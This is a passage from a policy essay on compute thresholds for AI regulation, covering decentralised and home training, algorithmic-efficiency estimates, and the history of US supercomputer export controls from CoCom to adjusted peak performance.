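| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2×10^25 |
| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (a thousand times the largest decentralised runs of 2025) | about 6×10^26 |
| A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's | 3×10^27 |

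Epoch AI concluded that decentralised projects probably won't reach the frontier this decade, but that they limit which models a government can control through data centres. The table suggests that a rule aimed at the frontier has a wide margin over decentralised training runs, but the threshold for a ban at 10^24 FLOP is only about twice the compute of a run that has already happened. Folding@home's volunteers would have reached 10^24 FLOP in about three months, even if their computers had trained a model at only 5% of their peak speed.

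Low limits also have to work against developers who try to evade them. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modelled a well-funded developer trying to avoid registration and concluded that it could exceed the existing and proposed thresholds, at a higher cost, unless governments also tracked chips, protected whistleblowers and limited the memory of unregistered clusters. The model extrapolates far beyond any published run, but it comes from the institute whose researchers proposed the strictest limit and have good reason to want it to work. These measures would require officials to track AI chips in small groups, much as nuclear inspectors track small amounts of plutonium, but not to search anyone's laptop.

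### Phones and laptops

Alexander also cites Plan A's estimate that one frontier run would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. His essay doesn't give the assumptions behind it, but a rough calculation shows what they would have to be.

Suppose there are 7 billion such devices, with an average speed of 3×10^12 FLOP/s because most are phones and a few have good graphics cards. Then 5–10% of them have a total rated speed of 1×10^21 to 2×10^21 FLOP/s, ten to twenty times that of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. A run of 6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 7×10^19 useful operations a second. Those devices would have to achieve between 3% and 7% of their rated speed, compared with about 40% in a data centre.

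That allows for a large loss, but the real loss is probably larger. The pattern that gave a factor of six for 10,000 sites gives about 50 for half a billion devices, which would reduce 40% to under 1%. This extends the pattern too far for the exact figure to be reliable. Memory is a further problem, because the parameters of a trillion-parameter model would fill 250 phones with 8 GB of memory each, before counting the other data that training needs. Those phones would have to exchange results over home internet connections, and some would drop out whenever their owners unplugged them and took them to work.

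The 5–10% figure is also misleading, because far fewer people would have to take part if they all had fast devices. A gaming card at 10^14 FLOP/s is about as fast as a hundred phones. If gaming cards could achieve 5% of their rated speed, about 14 million of them, or roughly 0.2% of all devices, would be enough for the same run. They would cost about $28 billion new.

Alexander's conclusion still holds. He argued that even the Chinese government couldn't secretly enlist 5–10% of the world's computers, and it couldn't secretly enlist 14 million owners of expensive gaming cards either. The project would also need about 30 times the peak speed of Folding@home, which drew on volunteers worldwide for a popular cause. A rule on giant computers can therefore leave out household machines for now, as long as it targets something near the frontier.

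### Running a model that somebody else has trained

All of this concerns training. Running a finished model takes about a third as many operations per token. The number of tokens differs more, since a model may train on ten trillion but use only a thousand to answer a question.

By the rule C = 6 × N × D, training a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes 1.8×10^24 FLOP. A single gaming card running at 10^14 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation would need about 1,400 years to do this. But if the finished model's parameters are rounded to four bits each, they take up 15 GB and fit easily in an RTX 5090's memory. At 1,790 GB/s, the card can read them all about 120 times a second. This limits it to about 120 tokens a second for one user, but even half that speed is faster than most people read.

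A much larger model can run on several of these cards. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 GB, the memory of 16 such cards, which together cost about $32,000. That is a lot for a household but little for a small business or a criminal gang. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training the latest open-weight models at more than $100 million. Once the developer has published the files, anyone can run the model for the price of the hardware.

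Running and training also overlap more than they used to. Many developers now improve a model after its main training run by having it attempt many problems, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary running, and scattered machines can do it using copies of the model that are a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-2, starting with a model of 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the parameters. If this stage keeps growing, small machines will be able to do more of the work of making a model, although somebody will still have to train the starting model.

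Giant computers keep one advantage in running models because they can run far more copies at once. A person with a gaming card can run one assistant or a few, while a company that wanted the 20 million automated researchers described earlier would still need enormous data centres. Controlling the largest machines therefore works against dangers that depend on many copies, both when models are trained and when they are run. It doesn't stop people from running a model that is dangerous even as a single copy, such as one that can explain how to make a virus. If somebody publishes the files of such a model, a limit on training comes too late, and a government that wanted to stop people from running it would have to inspect their home computers.

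## How fast the line moves

Home computers get faster every year, and developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing. Christiano claimed in 2016 that any argument about giant computers will apply to ordinary computers later, and history supports him if we consider only speed.

### From ASCI Red to a games console

In 1997 the world's fastest computer was ASCI Red, which Intel built for the American government to simulate nuclear explosions. It performed just over 10^12 FLOP/s, cost about $50 million and drew about 850 kilowatts. By 2008 AMD was selling a gaming card, the Radeon HD 4870, with a slightly higher rated speed for $299. Sony's PlayStation 4 passed ASCI Red in 2013, and a phone now reaches about the same speed.

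The 11-year interval is a little too short, because it compares ASCI Red's measured speed on 64-bit numbers with the gaming card's theoretical speed on 32-bit numbers. On 64-bit numbers, gaming cards caught up in about 2012, after 15 years. By either comparison, a rule written in 1997 to cover only the fastest computer would have covered gaming cards by about 2012, unless someone had raised the threshold.

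The next repetition could take longer. ASCI Red contained more than 7,000 Pentium Pro processors, a chip also sold in desktop computers, so it was several thousand times as fast as an ordinary machine. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is about a million times as fast as a good gaming card. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that the speed per dollar of graphics chips used for AI doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 1.4x a year. Alexander's figure in Astral Codex Ten, a 30% yearly fall in the price of a FLOP, is almost the same. At 1.4x a year, a gaming card would take about 41 years to reach the cluster's 10^20 FLOP/s. To run on the 1.5 kilowatts or so that an American wall socket supplies, it would also have to be about 47,000 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

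Computers of similar speed aren't always equally dangerous. The PlayStation 4 matched ASCI Red's speed, but its owners still couldn't build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI that can break into computer networks needs no such material, so the comparison with ASCI Red is less reassuring about AI.

### The compute that a capability needs

Speed is also only half of the calculation. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as methods improve, so an ordinary machine never has to match today's giant computer to repeat what that computer did. If both trends hold steady, the time until it can is:

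t = ln(C / H) / ln(h × a)

C is the training compute the capability needs today, and H is the compute an ordinary machine can supply in a time its owner would accept. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of h and the compute needed falls by a factor of a.

A good gaming card at 10^14 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation does about 1.3×10^21 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 8,000 times as large. If hardware improves 1.4x a year and efficiency 3x, the gap shrinks 4.2x a year and closes in a little over six years. If efficiency improves 6x a year instead, the gap closes in about four years.

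Past prices suggest that a combined rate of about 4x a year is realistic. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8x a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2x a year.

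### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using data from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. It tested dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of values fitted the data. It counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

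MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. Its author, Aaron Scher, sorted models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on a broad index of tests. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line, and about 60x a year on a weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement. He forecast a 20x fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

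Part of the difference is that Scher's figure includes later stages of training, which have improved a lot since 2023. He also measured how quickly developers catch up with a level somebody else has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods, train on text from a stronger model, and prepare for tests whose contents they know. One commenter on the full post thought a fall of 16x to 26x a year was reasonable for the compute needed to reach a test score but too high for real catching up.

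Estimates from lines like these are also very noisy. If a developer matched a month-old model with a fifth of the compute, repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply compute efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analysis of its own data would produce that figure.

Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The estimates he collected range from 1.1x to 300x a year, including their margins of error. His own best guess was 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x, though he said it might change from day to day. He also doubted that better algorithms explained most of it. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so 10x a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the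 two designs don't look that different.

Ho thought much of the gain came from better training text, including text written by other models. Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated and needed 3% of the training compute. A home user can catch up this way only if somebody has already trained the large model, which usually takes a giant computer.

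### Whether small machines get the same gains

The rate also seems to depend on how much compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and surveyed other research for the rest. At small scales they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, or at most about 1.5x a year.

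Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the amount of compute. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design for language models, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. They concluded that the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text probably account for most of the progress. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have been these two changes yielding more as companies used about four times as much compute each year.

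A rate measured at the frontier may be too high for a small machine like the gaming card. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6x a year when the data and model size stay the same. The larger study's results imply about 2.2x a year at 10^23 FLOP, though that figure extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. Neither figure includes gains from better data or later training. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

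| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until one card can do a 10^25 run | Years for a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | methods stop improving | 27 | 34 |
| 1.6x | Gundlach | 11 | 14 |
| 3x | Epoch AI, 2024 | 6 | 8 |
| 6x | double the 2024 estimate | 4 | 5 |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 2 | 2.5 |

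The shortest times in the table are the least reliable, because they assume that one card would benefit from every gain the big companies have made. At 3x a year, the card would be training with about 10^22 FLOP after six years. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens of text per parameter, which with that much compute means a model with about 9 billion parameters. Training it by the usual methods takes roughly 150 GB of memory, but the best gaming card of 2025 has 32 GB. The owner could instead train a model with under 2 billion parameters on about 900 billion tokens, but nobody knows whether a model that small could ever match one trained today with 10^25 FLOP.

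The owner would also need good training text and would have to get everything right the first time, since a failed run would waste a year. But one card is a modest machine. Someone with 100 of them would close the gap in about three years at the 3x rate, if the cards worked together without losing much efficiency.

### What a fixed threshold catches and misses

A threshold in FLOP goes wrong in two ways at once. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross it, and as methods improve, a model of the kind it was meant to cover can stay below it. If a 10^26 run costs $70 million at the start, as Heim and Koessler estimated, and hardware improves 1.4x a year and efficiency 3x, the figures change as follows:

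| | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 10^26 run | $70 million | $36 million | $13 million |
| Compute for a model as capable as the first 10^26 run produced | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 4×10^23 FLOP |
| Cost of that model | $70 million | $4 million | $54,000 |

After five years, a medium-sized company that spends $13 million on a model would have to report it under a law like California's, even if the model is unremarkable by then. A developer who spends $54,000 to reproduce the capabilities that originally worried legislators would be far below the reporting threshold. The ban that MIRI's researchers proposed, at 10^24 FLOP, would stay effective longer, but after a little over four years it would permit a model as capable as the first one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

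### Compute spent after the main run

Ho says that nobody outside the companies has enough data on the later stages of training to measure a trend, and that none of the efficiency estimates he reviewed fully accounts for them. If later training is improving quickly, those estimates are too low.

Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, describes another possible threat to training thresholds in *The Closing Window*. A model that is harmless when it answers quickly might become dangerous when it spends more compute thinking about each answer, in which case a government would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. Barnett adds that if dangerous answers take a lot of compute, only large clusters that inspectors already watch may be able to produce them.

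Whether a home computer is enough depends on the task. A top gaming card running a model with 30 billion parameters can generate a million tokens of reasoning in a little over two hours, so a home computer can handle a task that needs only one long line of thought. If the task takes many thousands of separate attempts, or has to be done before defenders react, the owner of a data centre has an enormous advantage. Longer thinking therefore makes a threshold on training compute less effective, but it often strengthens the case for monitoring big clusters.

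Barnett is more worried about models that can do AI research. If copies of such a model running on small machines found better training methods, they would reduce the compute needed for the next model without a large training run.

### The lag of open models and home machines

Because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, home users will be able to run a dangerous model long before they can train one. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to become as capable as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months, if trends held. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American government had already banned Fable for a time because officials feared that hackers and terrorists would use it. The government lifted the ban once Anthropic promised extra safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove safeguards like these.

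An open model may still be too large for a household, since one with a trillion parameters needs about 16 top gaming cards. How soon an equally good model could fit on one card again depends on the rate of progress. Under the 20-token rule, the number of parameters is proportional to the square root of the training compute. If the compute needed falls 3x a year, an equally good model 16 times smaller would arrive in about five years. At MIRI's median of 16x a year, it would take two. This is a rough estimate, and developers can shorten the wait by training small models on far more text than under the 20-token rule.

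In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that it used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores substantially better on MMLU. GPT-3 was more than eight times as large and ran in data centres, while gpt-oss-20b runs on a gaming graphics card. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, think demand for data centres may fall as people move to small models on their own devices, and note that Apple and Google already support running AI on phones.

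The lag before frontier models can run at home could also grow. Companies release open models by choice, and Alexander doubts that anyone would spend $10 billion on a model in 2030 and then give it away. Governments may also forbid such releases. The lag therefore depends partly on policy, so a government can influence it without regulating home computers.

### Raising the line or lowering it

The simplest response to a moving frontier is to move the threshold with it, for example by keeping it at one tenth of the largest run's compute. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold does too. If the compute needed to reproduce a dangerous frontier model also falls threefold a year, the threshold rises 15-fold a year relative to that compute, and a copy could escape the rule after about ten months.

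Pilz and colleagues give a good reason to watch the frontier anyway. They describe how falling costs let more people reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and let everyone get more from the same budget (the performance effect). The performance effect benefits the biggest spenders too, so they usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. A regulator who watches the frontier will see a danger when it first appears but won't be able to stop it from spreading.

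A regulator who wants to prevent the danger has to lower the line instead. Scher and colleagues accept that, with progress of 3x a year, the cluster size that inspectors must monitor would also shrink 3x a year. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single H100 in two and a half years. With consumer hardware improving at 1.4x a year, one good gaming card would exceed the limit after about three and a half years. They included a margin of safety when they chose 16, so the authority could use up some of that margin before lowering the limit. Even so, they write that a "non-draconian" system could survive only a few years of such progress. Barnett thinks that controlling compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

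That is close to what Togelius predicted, except that it happens after some years and only if methods keep improving. This is why MIRI's researchers want to stop the methods from improving.

### Restricting research

If progress in methods stopped completely, it would be 27 years before one card could manage a 10^25 run, compared with six at the usual rate, as the first row of the table of years shows. No limit on chips that leaves research alone could cause such a long delay.

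Limits on algorithmic research would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and would let inspectors check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. But one discovery can undo years of restraint. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2x, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Unlike a chip, which can be moved to a monitored building once an inspector finds it, a method can't be withdrawn once it is published, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

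He lists other obstacles. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors from a rival state. AI systems that could do the research themselves would make restrictions on people much less useful. The restrictions would also do considerable harm to science. Scher and colleagues hope to leave other fields almost untouched, but they admit that the restriction would have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

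Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make companies publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with the same compute could build comparable ones. Publication would spread power among more companies and countries, as intended, but it would also give every new method to people with unregistered machines. The plan therefore depends much more than MIRI's on knowing where the chips are.

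A cap on giant computers might slow research even if the research itself were not banned. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the recorded gain in efficiency came from using more compute, and such gains would shrink if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports similar evidence that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. It would be unwise to count on a slowdown, though, because companies that could no longer buy more chips would still have a strong incentive to find more efficient methods.

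### Limiting consumer hardware

Plan A's controls on home computers would begin if production of consumer hardware seemed on course to reach about twice today's level. Governments would either cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require redesigned chips. They could also combine the two by requiring permits for ordinary chips and setting no limit on redesigned ones. Alexander says that production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, unless AI caused an economic boom.

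The mid-2030s date implies growth of about 8% a year. That is hard to reconcile with chips that improve 1.4x a year, unless people buy fewer of them or the 8% refers to the number of devices instead of their computing power. If households kept buying as many gaming cards, and the cards improved 1.4x a year, the cards' combined speed would double in about two years.

The trigger also doesn't account for better training methods. If the compute needed falls 3x a year, the share of the world's phones and computers needed for one frontier run would drop from Plan A's 5–10% to about 0.02–0.04% after five years, or 1.4–2.9 million devices, even if production never grew. A government that wanted the rule to work would have to tie it to what a set of home machines could train, and the permits or the redesign would probably then come sooner.

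Barnett suggests a milder measure for AI chips. Governments could limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing over the internet, so that the chips stay in a few large buildings. This would cost little now and not affect gaming cards. But a university department would lose the independence of owning its machines, and everyone would depend more on the few companies that rent out computing.

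### Using the time to build defences

All these measures are meant to hold the line in place, whereas Pilz and colleagues would use the time before it fails. If costs fall 4.2x a year, a developer with one hundredth of the leader's budget can reproduce the leader's model after about 3.2 years. If they fall as fast as MIRI's highest estimate implies, it would take about one year. During that time, the leading companies could tell governments what their models can do and use the models to find and fix security flaws in software before weaker models can exploit those flaws. This period ends immediately if a company publishes the model's parameters or a spy steals them.

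The approach requires almost no control over ordinary people's computers, but it works only where defenders can keep up. A bank can install a software patch overnight, but a vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone who needs it. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker one had designed. Scher and colleagues reject defence as a substitute for a halt because they think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They don't show that the likelihood is that high, though a single such technology would be enough to prove them right.

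Some dangerous tools may never need a giant computer. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. A good gaming card could do that much computation in about a month. Even MIRI's lower limit, at which monitoring begins, is a hundred times higher. For tools this small, Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening by the companies that make DNA to order.

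## What happened to the line drawn around supercomputers

Regulators have dealt with a moving line around powerful computers before. From the 1940s the United States limited exports of advanced technology to hostile countries, and by the mid-1980s it needed a way to separate supercomputers from all other computers. This history helps show whether such a line can hold while computers improve, and whether control spreads from the largest machines to ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence on the second question, because an American company or household could buy any computer it could afford and needed permission only to send one abroad.

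### From nearly every computer to the fastest few

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate limits on exports to the communist bloc. Until the mid-1980s the American limits covered nearly every kind of computer, and a company needed the Commerce Department's approval before selling one to a communist country. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study funded by the Commerce Department, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged that the Cold War controls had worked remarkably well. They found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer.

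Personal computers made a rule this broad impossible to enforce. Factories around the world made millions of them, they were easy to carry, and countless dealers sold them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. The government therefore narrowed its rule from almost all computers to the fastest ones, the reverse of what opponents of compute governance expect.

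In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly control the ten or so fastest machines, by name. A foreign buyer might have to accept 24-hour surveillance, limits on who could enter the room, and software that recorded what the computer was doing. This is close to the arrangement Christiano imagined in 2016, in which an authority watches a few large sites and leaves everyone else alone. The conditions also gave buyers a reason to look elsewhere. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 on terms that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Put off by the price and the conditions, Indian engineers began building their own machines from commercial processors. By 1992 they had one with 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5×10^9 FLOP/s.

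### A number for "supercomputer"

A list of names soon went out of date, so in 1991 the two governments adopted a numerical definition based on a measure called composite theoretical performance. Exporters calculated it from the hardware design, without running any software. It estimated a machine's maximum speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula counted both whole-number and floating-point arithmetic, gave more credit for operations on longer numbers, and partly accounted for the connections inside the machine. One MTOPS is very roughly a million FLOP/s.

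A revision in January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers, with Western Europe and Japan in the first and countries such as Iran and Libya in the fourth. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel, and most of the later argument was about its thresholds. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, gives the thresholds for 1996 and 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the last one in the table. The right-hand column compares each threshold with a present-day phone at 10^12 FLOP/s.

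| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Applied to | Share of a phone's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan | 0.02% |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | the same definition | 0.15% |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | military buyers in tier 3 | 0.2% |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | civilian buyers in tier 3 | 0.7% |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in tier 3 | 2.8% |
| January 2002 | 190,000 (up from 85,000) | tier 3 countries such as China, India and Russia | 19% |

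The comparison slightly overstates the phone's speed, because phones reach their rated speed on shorter numbers. Even so, the threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, or about 1.9x a year, and was still often out of date. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limits because the company's workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers) now counted as supercomputers.

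### Two levels that have to stay apart

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to choose the number that didn't depend on who complained most. They began with three premises: some important military problems need a very fast computer, some hostile countries could use one, and the computers have features that let a government control them. If the first two are false, control has no purpose, and if the third is false, it won't work.

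From these premises they derived two levels of performance:

L = the most powerful computer that governments cannot keep from a determined buyer

U = the least computing power that an important military use needs, among the uses that need more than L

A sensible threshold lies between L and U. If it is set below L, officials waste their time on machines that anybody can get, and if it is set above U, they release a machine that an adversary needs. L rises as better computers reach the mass market. When L passes U, no threshold can protect the military use that set U, and the next most demanding use sets a new U. If no important use remains above L, no threshold is valid.

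How hard a computer is to control depends on how it is sold as much as on its speed. Small machines are easier to smuggle, and old ones are hard to trace once resold. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen installations, but companies disagreed about when this becomes difficult, with estimates from about 200 installations to several thousand. Upgrades were a particular problem because a customer could buy a modest server for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later add processors without telling the maker. Goodman and colleagues assumed that these servers became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale.

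On that basis they put L at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Their survey of military uses found one group that needed about 7,000 MTOPS, including some radar and acoustic work, and another that needed about 10,000, including weather forecasts precise enough for military operations. In 1995 the government could therefore set a threshold above L and below both groups. Their detailed estimate of L rises from 4,200 in 1995 to 7,600 in 1997, or about 35% a year, so L would pass the first group by 1997 and, at the same rate, the second in 1998. In January 1996 the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers, which was at the top of the range they thought reasonable and was likely to last about a year.

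They also wrote that a threshold would ideally sit just below a large group of military uses and just above a large group of installed machines. Such a threshold would meet two of the tests from the start of this report, since effects would jump near the line and few owners would be close to it. They warned that such a position might not exist.

The study found that no threshold could any longer restrict most military uses. About two-thirds of the weapons development programmes it examined could use clusters of machines that nobody could control. Nuclear weapons and code-breaking had been the main reasons for the controls, but code-breakers could use clusters too. Controls on computers would have "little or no effect" on a country developing its first nuclear weapon, though they might hinder work on a more advanced one.

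Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to name a use that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and impossible without a computer that governments could still control.

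U was always less reliable than L. Sales figures and product catalogues were enough to estimate L, but estimating U required knowing what foreign weapons laboratories were doing. The 1998 study complained that American officials had answered few of its questions about this. GAO reported that nobody had assessed what particular countries would gain from faster machines, either before the 1996 change or since.

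### The same two levels for AI

For AI, L would be the largest training run someone could complete on hardware the authority can't track, and U the smallest run that produces a dangerous model. MIRI's treaty drafters thought clusters of around 100 H100s would start to be hard to find. On their assumptions, such a cluster can do about 3×10^24 FLOP in a year, several times as much as the largest published training run done over the internet. Nobody knows U, but if it were 10^26 FLOP, there would be a gap of about 32-fold in which to put a threshold.

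If hardware improved 1.4x a year and methods did not improve, that gap would last about ten years. If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, it would last less than two and a half years. At those combined rates, with U at 10^25, it would close in about ten months.

Military uses of supercomputers also came to need less computing power as programmers improved their methods, but Goodman and colleagues described this change as slow. Most of the movement was in L, which changed at a rate close to that of today's hardware. In AI, U moves faster than L, and export rules and chip registers cannot stop it from falling.

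A government has some influence over L. Workstations in the 1990s reached buyers through large dealer networks, while a few companies supply today's AI chips. If officials tracked every AI chip from the factory, someone who wanted to train a model in secret might have to use gaming cards. A hundred good ones can do about 1.3×10^23 FLOP in a year if they work together without extra losses. With U at 10^26, the gap would then last about four and a half years instead of two and a half, but a rule that tracks small numbers of chips covers many more owners.

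### A desktop and a games console

Home computers reached the export-control threshold at the end of the 1990s. In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that scored above 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which the 1996 rules began to restrict sales to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Apple boasted that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon, and made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the G4. President Clinton had already announced higher thresholds that summer, and the restrictions stopped applying to the G4 when those took effect.

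Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million consoles in the first month. According to Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000), the Japanese government listed the console and its memory card among general-purpose products related to conventional weapons, because their parts might be useful in missile guidance. Hong, writing for the trade site Game Developer, says the original reason was the console's encryption technology. Japanese law required a licence to export possible military technology worth more than about $472, so anyone sending two consoles abroad would have needed a licence.

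The ministry relented within days of the first press reports. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quoted the trade minister as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and the article reported that the company saw the restrictions as little more than extra paperwork.

Both cases support the view that there is no natural line, since a rule about supercomputers covered a desktop computer and a rule about weapons parts covered a game console. But the Japanese rule seems to have concerned particular components, so it is weaker evidence about speed thresholds than people who retell the story tend to assume. Neither government responded by licensing desktops or consoles in general. Muffett, in *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, cites the console controls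 as a reason to expect laws limiting how much computing power people may have at home. The controls are poor support for that prediction, because they applied only to exports and Japan loosened them within weeks.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

Clusters were a more serious problem for the line, because they let a buyer exceed the threshold by combining machines that each fell below it. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues largely left clusters out of their estimate of L. Networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the links inside a supercomputer, so clusters worked well mainly on problems that split into nearly independent parts. Poor connections between machines also affect attempts to train AI over the internet.

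Five years later GAO called the export controls ineffective. Using readily available parts, people had built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 threshold. A research centre in India already had one. Another Indian facility, which the American government had blacklisted over its possible links to weapons programmes, was advertising a new cluster-based design. A study by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Scientists at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, added that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did automatically.

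According to the argument for spreading control, officials should have extended the rule to ordinary machines at this point. GAO listed a dozen ideas for fixing the system, some of which would have made it much more intrusive. Officials could attach to each exported computer a tag that reported back to the United States, or rate every machine by the fastest configuration its owner could later create. Experts objected that a customer could tamper with a tag, and that even remote monitoring wouldn't show what a computer was being used for. In 1998 GAO had also suggested physically modifying machines to prevent upgrades, but the agencies never examined that option. When GAO asked for an expert panel in 2000, the Commerce and Defense Departments said they didn't need one.

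The government raised the threshold, sometimes before it had to. In 2002 it raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, based on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a machine, according to IT World Canada. It concluded that the government had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry.

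In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × speed)

Speed is measured in trillions of floating-point operations a second on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were used in many traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. The new threshold was 0.75, so a machine made of vector processors could reach about 0.8×10^12 FLOP/s before it needed a licence, while one made of other processors could reach 2.5×10^12.

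This was meant to measure a computer's type as well as its speed. It made accidents like the Power Mac less likely, because home users have little need for fast 64-bit arithmetic. But it could not stop a buyer from connecting several exempt machines, and officials have since had to raise the threshold again.

### When control spreads

Export controls on computers shrank for twenty years, but other controls have grown. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh describes several mechanisms by which accepting one decision can make a more drastic one more likely, using the example of gun registration leading to confiscation. These mechanisms apply to computers to very different degrees.

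A first step in regulation can make the next one easier. If guns are registered, the police know where to go if a later government bans them. The supercomputer rules had little effect like this, because knowing where a few hundred Crays were didn't help anyone find ten million PCs. A rule on AI chips might have more. Once factories fit every AI chip with a switch that lets a government halt it, the government can use the switch on a small laboratory almost as easily as on a giant data centre. This wouldn't affect gaming cards unless they had the switch too.

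*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2002, an earlier draft) also discusses slopes that begin with an "enforcement need". Some voters would accept having no law, or a law that works, but dislike one that people openly ignore. If a mild rule fails, they may support searches or penalties that they would have rejected at the start. Clusters created this situation in 2000, but it led to a weaker rule rather than a harsher one. When people ignore a law, a government can tighten or loosen it, depending on how much it minds giving up.

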